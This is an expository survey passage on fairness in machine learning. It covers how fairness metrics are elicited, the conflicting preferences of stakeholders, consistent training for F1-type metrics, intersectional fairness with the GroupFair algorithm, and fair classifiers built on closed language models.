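Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, ask far less of people. In their hypothetical example, a policy maker at a lender has to balance profit, the gap between age groups in the share of loans approved, and a weighted gap in error rates. For each pair, the policy maker states which is more important and by how much, on a scale from one to nine. These three ratings are enough, and they also allow a check on consistency. If profit is twice as important as one gap, and that gap is three times as important as the other, then profit should be six times as important as the other gap.

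The method is short because it only has to find the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues assume that the lender already knows its error costs, a $10,000 loss on a default against a $2,000 profit on a repaid loan, and they fix the formula for each gap. Hiranandani and colleagues object that people find ratio questions hard. The units are also unclear, since "Profit is three times as important as the gap" has no clear meaning until someone says how many dollars correspond to a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by first showing the policy maker charts of the profits and gaps that different thresholds produce. When the weights are already settled, a binary search for $\lambda$ alone would take about 20 comparisons at a tolerance of 0.05 and would avoid ratio questions.

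### Squared gaps

In the 2020 formula, a gap of 20 percentage points is twice as bad as a gap of 10. Someone who tolerates small differences but strongly objects to large ones might prefer to square the gaps, which makes the larger one four times as bad. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to metrics of this kind.

Their approach relies on a small piece of a curve being almost straight. With a single rate $x$, a quadratic metric $dx + \tfrac{1}{2}Bx^2$ has slope $d + Bx$. Measuring the slope at two points would give $B$, because the slope changes by $B$ for each unit of $x$. With several rates, the algorithm runs the linear search inside a small ball around each of several points, treating the metric as linear there. Each search finds only the direction of the slope, because comparisons don't show how strongly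 someone prefers a classifier. The algorithm therefore needs one extra search to put the directions on a common scale.

The balls must be small enough for the linear approximation to hold, but large enough for the classifiers in them to differ noticeably, or people may not be able to tell which they prefer. At a tolerance of 0.01, the simulated respondents answered an average of 332 questions for two classes and two groups, and about 19,000 for five of each. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method for general quadratic metrics can use far fewer questions, and recommend reducing the number of weights, for example by giving similar classes the same error costs.

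They also tested the 2020 method on a respondent who squares the gaps. The table shows how well different metrics reproduced that respondent's ranking of classifiers on two datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half.

| Metric used for ranking | Income data | Credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with equal weight on all gaps | 0.376 | 0.495 |
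| True error weights, ignoring fairness | 0.592 | 0.906 |
| Recovered by the 2020 method | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Recovered by the 2022 method | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The 2020 method ranks about 98% of pairs the same way as the respondent, even though its formula is wrong. So for choosing among existing classifiers, the exact shape of the penalty matters much less than whether the respondent is asked about fairness. On the credit data, ignoring fairness gave better rankings than including it with default weights.

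Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that internet companies could get thousands of answers from A/B tests, treating users' engagement as their preference. This would be a poor way to learn about fairness. Each user sees only their own results, not the gap between groups, and may keep using a site that treats other people badly. To ask the questions, the company would also have to make decisions about one group by coin toss.

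### What the formula leaves out

Both versions assume that every person belongs to exactly one known group. An employer who wants fairness by race and by gender has to divide applicants into every combination of the two, which can turn two groups into four and raise the number of questions from about 80 to about 280. An employer with no record of applicants' race can't calculate the gaps.

The formulas also can't represent demographic parity, because they compare only error rates. The perfect classifier in the earlier hiring example selected 50% of one group and 20% of the other, but it made no errors in either group, so both formulas give it a fairness violation of zero. Someone who objected to that result couldn't express the objection through any choice of weights.

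The formulas also don't cover individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions, because they use only group averages. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) criticises research on fairness preferences in general for limiting people to existing metrics, and cites studies in which people needed and preferred custom ones. In one line of that work, people choose which personal features to consider instead of starting from a fixed list of protected groups. In elicitation, people determine only the weights in a formula whose terms someone else has chosen.

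### Whose idea of fairness

Hiranandani and colleagues allow the oracle to be a group of experts or an entire population, but the members of such a group may not share a single metric. In Zhang and colleagues' example of bail, a defendant wants to avoid being wrongly jailed, a judge worries about releasing someone who will re-offend, and the public may be concerned about bias against disadvantaged groups.

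Takuya Yokota and Yuri Nakao of Fujitsu measured disagreement of this kind in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*. In December 2022, they asked 837 people in the United States to choose 20 times between two hypothetical job-matching models. Each question showed ten applicants' race, expertise and actual hiring result, along with the two models' predictions, which differed for only two applicants. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each person put on four performance metrics and three fairness metrics, then sorted the people into five clusters.

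The two largest clusters contained 745 people (89%) and showed no particular preference about fairness. Among those who did have a preference, a cluster of 41 favoured equal opportunity and selection by expertise, and gave low priority to equal selection rates for Black and White applicants. Another cluster of 22 put equal selection rates first and equal opportunity last. The 2020 formula could represent a preference for equal opportunity, but not for selection by expertise or equal selection rates.

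These percentages are weak evidence about the public, because almost 95% of participants said they had developed a machine learning model and 89% were White. Some of the differences between clusters may also be noise, since twenty choices are very few for estimating seven weights per person, especially when the metrics overlap. But the study illustrates Yokota and Nakao's point that averaging everyone's preferences could erase a minority's concern for fairness. If nine members of a panel have a $\lambda$ of 0.1 and the tenth has 0.6, the average is 0.15, and the panel chooses classifier A from the earlier example.

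Koyejo has worked on combining conflicting views in a simpler setting. The method in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) asks experts to classify individual cases, because comparing confusion matrices may be harder. The paper shows that a group of experts with different thresholds is equivalent to one expert whose threshold varies at random. The algorithm picks a case, takes a vote and moves its estimate of the threshold up or down. Suppose five doctors would flag a patient when the chance of cancer reaches 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 50%, respectively. Three of them would flag a patient with a 20% chance, so the majority's threshold must be at or below 20%. The search ends at 15%, the median. Requiring a smaller or larger share of votes makes it end at a different threshold in the range. A doctor can't gain by exaggerating. The method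 was tested only in simulations.

A median exists because thresholds lie along a line. The same is true of $\lambda$ when a panel agrees on all the other weights. For any two classifiers, the preference switches at no more than one value of $\lambda$, so a majority always sides with the member whose $\lambda$ is in the middle. If panel members disagree about which gaps matter, majority preferences can form a cycle. The table below gives an example with three classifiers and three panel members, each of whom cares about only one column.

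| Classifier | Overall error | Gap in misses | Gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Y | 15% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Z | 20% | 5 points | 0 points |

Two of the three members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No metric can reproduce this panel's answers, because no set of scores can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. An elicitation algorithm would still return weights, but they would depend on which pairs the panel happened to compare.

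Vote totals can also hide disagreement. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise comparisons can't distinguish structured disagreement from noise. If half a panel ranks the classifiers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X, every pair gets a 50–50 vote, exactly as it would if everyone answered at random. If people instead pick the best of the three, the divided panel never picks Y, while the random one picks it a third of the time. Metric elicitation uses only pairwise comparisons and treats close votes as errors, so it could make two opposed camps look like one undecided respondent.

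Running the search separately for each person would preserve the differences but would require many more questions. Somebody would then have to choose among the resulting metrics, and Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had no concrete answer about who the oracles should be. They also warned that mistakes in eliciting a fairness metric could leave the groups it is meant to protect worse off.

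## Training fair classifiers when groups overlap

A developer who knows which metric to use still has to train a classifier that scores well on it. Koyejo has developed methods for this, first for metrics such as F1 and later for fairness requirements. His 2020 work on fairness covers overlapping groups, such as women and Black people. The elicitation methods can't handle such groups directly.

### Thresholds for ratio metrics

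A training method is consistent for a metric if, for any margin, however small, the probability that the trained classifier scores within that margin of the Bayes-optimal classifier approaches 1 as the training data grow. *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* (2014), by Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, gives two consistent methods for metrics that are ratios of two weighted sums of confusion-matrix entries.

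Both methods rely on the fact that the best classifier for such a metric still uses a threshold on probability. F1 is a good example. If $\pi$ is the share of cases that are positive and $\gamma$ is the share that the classifier flags, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{\pi + \gamma}$$

No classifier scores above $L^*$, so $2\,TP - L^*(\pi+\gamma)$ is never positive, and it equals zero only for the best classifier. The best classifier is therefore the one that maximises this expression. Flagging a person whose probability is $p$ adds $2p$ to the first term and takes away $L^*$, so it pays to flag them when

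$$p \ge \frac{L^*}{2}$$

Other ratios have different thresholds. The threshold for recall, the share of positives found, is zero because flagging everyone finds every positive. The threshold for precision, the share of flagged people who are positive, equals the highest achievable precision, so the classifier flags only the people most likely to be positive.

The threshold that maximises F1 depends on how predictable the data are. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 40%, which treats a missed cancer as equal to 1.5 false alarms. If the best is 0.4, the threshold is 20%, and a missed cancer counts as four false alarms. If a hospital trained for F1, its trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms would change whenever its scans became easier to read, even if nobody had decided to change it. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) point out in *Thresholding Classifiers to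 Maximize F1 Score* that, in the extreme case where a classifier has no useful information, flagging everybody maximises F1.

A developer doesn't know $L^*$ in advance, so the threshold has to come from the data. The first of the 2014 methods splits the training data in two. It estimates probabilities from one part, then tries thresholds on the other and keeps the one with the best score. The second method trains a separate classifier for each candidate threshold $\delta$, weighting missed positives by $1-\delta$ and false alarms by $\delta$, and keeps the one that scores best.

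On a dataset of photographed scenes, these methods raised F1 from 0.395 with a 50% threshold to 0.689 and 0.592. On news articles, the 50% threshold did slightly better than either method when the average included topics with very few positive examples. Consistency does not guarantee good performance on small samples, and it is hard to choose a threshold well from only a few positive examples.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, make this objection and add another. The 2014 guarantee assumes that training can produce any classifier. If a developer uses only straight-line boundaries, changing the threshold shifts the line but can't rotate it, and the best line for an F-measure may have a different slope. Their method trains directly on an expression like the one above, searching for the right value of $L^*$.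 On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reached an F1 of 0.936, compared with 0.904 and 0.909 for the 2014 methods. On images of house numbers, the gain was less than 0.004.

Koyejo and various co-authors extended consistent training to multilabel classification in 2015, to more binary metrics in 2018, and to multioutput problems in 2019.

### Fair to each group but not to their combinations

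Suppose an employer has equal numbers of applicants from each combination of race and gender, and accepts them at these rates:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An employer can satisfy demographic parity for race and for gender while rejecting every Black man and every white woman. Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) cites a real case in which the combination of race and gender mattered, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 finding that facial recognition software performed particularly poorly for Black women.

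One remedy is to require fairness for more groups. With $M$ yes-or-no attributes, treating each attribute separately gives $2M$ overlapping groups. Dividing people by all the attributes at once gives $2^M$ intersectional groups, which do not overlap. An employer could also include every group defined by any selection of the attributes, such as women, young women and young Black women. That makes $3^M$ groups, because each definition can require an attribute, exclude it or ignore it.

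| Attributes | Separate groups | Intersectional groups | Groups of every kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| 7 | 14 | 128 | 2,187 |
| 12 | 24 | 4,096 | 531,441 |

One dataset that Yang and colleagues used has 12 protected attributes but only 1,994 rows, so at least 2,102 of its 4,096 possible intersections are empty. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the same reasons for not making each intersection a new protected group: the number of groups grows exponentially, and each has few samples.

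According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Fairness with Overlapping Groups; a Probabilistic Perspective* (2020), the definition of fairness that checks each attribute separately was not well motivated "aside from computational considerations". The hiring example supports this criticism. However, nobody can measure an acceptance rate in an empty group, so an employer with 12 attributes and 1,994 rows of data could check fairness for each attribute separately but not intersectional fairness.

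### What the best fair classifier looks like

Intersectional fairness implies fairness for the overlapping groups. The acceptance rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women, so if every intersectional group's rate is within five points of the overall rate, the rate for women is too. The hiring table shows that the reverse is false.

Yang and colleagues also give a less artificial counterexample. It has three attributes, each held by half the population, and every attribute a person has makes them more likely to be suitable. The table compares the most accurate classifiers that satisfy demographic parity under each of the two definitions, assuming that the classifier has exact information about who is suitable.

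| Attributes a person has | Share suitable | Share selected: separate fairness | Share selected: intersectional fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 86.4% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Two | 57.6% | 57.6% | 38.4% |
| One | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| None | 25.6% | 65.6% | 38.4% |
| Overall error | | 10.0% | 14.8% |

Separate fairness causes fewer errors, but the classifier selects people with all three attributes 19 percentage points less often than people with none, even though they are more than three times as likely to be suitable. Selecting fewer people with all three attributes or more people with none narrows three gaps at once, so the correction that adds the fewest errors changes selections only in those two groups. Other solutions have the same 10% error, but all have the same 19-point reversal.

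The main theorem of the 2020 paper uses the same averaging. Each overlapping group's confusion matrix is a weighted average of the matrices of the intersectional groups inside it, so a fairness limit on the overlapping groups is a limit on the intersectional ones. Within each intersectional group, the achievable matrices form a convex set, as they did for cancer patients, and any point in that set is a mix of two points on its edge. Cost-weighted classifiers, which are threshold rules when there are two classes, produce the points on the edge. The best fair classifier therefore has two cost-weighted classifiers for each intersectional group and picks between them at random, with fixed odds.

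For demographic parity, the thresholds have a simple form. Let $\pi_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population, and let $\mu_g$ be a penalty on the amount by which the group's selection rate exceeds the overall rate. Selecting someone whose probability of being suitable is $p$ risks an error with probability $1-p$, and rejecting them risks one with probability $p$. Adding the penalties gives the rule to select when

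$$p \ge \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{g \text{ containing the person}} \frac{\mu_g}{\pi_g} - \sum_{\text{all } g} \mu_g\right)$$

Suppose that men and women each make up half the applicants, as do Black and white people, and that the penalties are 0.10 for men and 0.06 for white applicants. The thresholds are then:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 42% | 52% |
| White applicants | 48% | 58% |

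Each applicant's total adjustment is the sum of the adjustments for race and gender. To apply it, the employer must know each applicant's race and gender when making the decision. The employer must also treat people with equal chances of being suitable differently, which conflicts with individual fairness. For example, a white woman with a 50% chance of being suitable gets the job, while a Black man with the same chance does not.

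### Finding the penalties

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, GroupFair, trains the best classifier under the current penalties and measures how far each group's rate is from the overall rate. It then raises the penalty where the gap exceeds the limit and lowers it where the gap is within the limit. After many rounds, it returns the average of all the classifiers it has trained, which means choosing one of them at random for each decision. Averaging evens out rounds that overcorrect in favour of one group.

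The plug-in version of GroupFair estimates everyone's probabilities once, so each round only recalculates thresholds. The weighted version doesn't need probability estimates, but it must train a new classifier every round. When groups don't overlap, each version matches a method from 2018.

Both versions are consistent under suitable conditions, meaning that as the amount of data grows, the error approaches that of the best fair classifier and the excess unfairness approaches zero. The speed depends on the number of groups and the size of the smallest one. The plug-in version also performs worse when its probability estimates are wrong. In its guarantee, the effect of these estimation errors is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population, so it is multiplied by 100 for a group that makes up 1%.

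Yang and colleagues ran experiments on four datasets of 1,000 to 2,020 rows, covering neighbourhood crime, income, credit and law students' bar exam results. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between any group's selection rate and that of the whole population. With attributes treated separately, both versions gave a better trade-off between error and fairness on all four datasets than an ordinary linear classifier trained with a regulariser that penalises unequal average predictions. The plug-in version broke the fairness limit more often on test data, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be due to errors in its probability estimates.

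They then required fairness for groups of every kind on three of the datasets and compared GroupFair with the method of Kearns and colleagues, which searches for the worst-treated group in each round. The two methods had roughly equal trade-offs, so they differed mainly in training time.

| Dataset | Attributes | Plug-in | Weighted | Worst-group search | Plug-in speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
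| Adult census | 7 | 700 s | 817 s | 2,214 s | 3 times |
| German credit | 3 | 13 s | 40 s | 822 s | 63 times |
| Law school | 3 | 18 s | 49 s | 1,674 s | 95 times |

The paper reports a speed-up of 10 to 100 times. That is right for German credit and Law school but not for Adult, where neither version was four times as fast. Adult has up to 2,187 groups, while the other two datasets have 27. GroupFair lists every group that appears in the data, and on Adult the plug-in version took only 8.5 seconds when it handled just the 14 separate groups. GroupFair's speed advantage probably shrinks as attributes are added, which is when an employer would need it most.

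The running times come from three small datasets, so they are not conclusive. One NeurIPS reviewer considered the datasets too small for comparing running times at all. Another asked why training on German credit and Law school was sometimes faster with more groups. On German credit, the weighted version took 187 seconds for separate attributes and 40 seconds for groups of every kind.

Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for the worst-treated group is as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best rule of a given type when no rule fits the data perfectly. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) note in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* that most methods for protecting subgroups assume this problem can be solved, although no efficient general algorithm is known.

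### Small groups

In a group of 20 people with a true selection rate of 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. To keep such noise from dominating, the tests on groups of every kind multiplied each gap by the group's share of the population, as Kearns and colleagues had done. A 50-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of people then counts the same as a one-point gap for a group that makes up half. This weighting is statistically reasonable, but it gives little protection to the small minorities that intersectional fairness is supposed to help.

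A NeurIPS reviewer raised a related worry about averaging violations over groups. Someone who wanted to discriminate against one group could make the average look small by adding many subsets of everyone else to the list. The experiments avoid this by reporting the largest violation, but when gaps are weighted by group size, the largest may still not reflect how badly a small minority is treated.

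### Overlapping groups with closed language models

In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) study classifiers built on closed language models, whose weights a developer can't see or retrain. They also assume that nobody records group membership at prediction time, so the developer can't look up the right threshold for each person.

Their solution is to use one prompt to ask the language model which class a case belongs to, and other prompts to ask which group. The developer collects the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, corrects them using labelled examples, and trains a small fair classifier on the results, without changing the language model. The fair training methods they tried include the 2018 method that GroupFair's weighted version generalises.

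Xian and colleagues tested overlapping groups on CivilComments, a collection of public comments, some of them toxic. The groups are comments that mention Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism or Buddhism, and one comment can mention several. The classifier is fair if it wrongly flags harmless comments at the same rate whichever religions they mention. The researchers used five yes-or-no prompts about the religions and a sixth about toxicity. They used the answers to estimate a probability for each of the 32 combinations of religions, with and without toxicity, and the fair classifier uses these 64 probabilities.

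This keeps the full set of intersections, as the 2020 theorem requires, but replaces known group membership with estimates. Small groups are still a problem because few comments mention several religions. Xian and colleagues therefore also weight each gap by the subgroup's share of all comments.

Across their five datasets, fair training generally gave better trade-offs than leaving the model's predictions unchanged, including with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. In most cases, the results got worse when they left out the group prompts. Exceptions included CivilComments, the COMPAS data on re-offending and a set of biographies. On COMPAS, the language models' answers identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 66% even after correction, compared with 50% for guessing.

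Weighting by subgroup size may partly explain the CivilComments result. The most accurate classifier had a weighted violation of only 0.007, which could mean an average gap of seven percentage points among subgroups whose shares add up to 10% of comments. With so little measured unfairness to remove, the test can't show whether estimating group membership helps when groups overlap.
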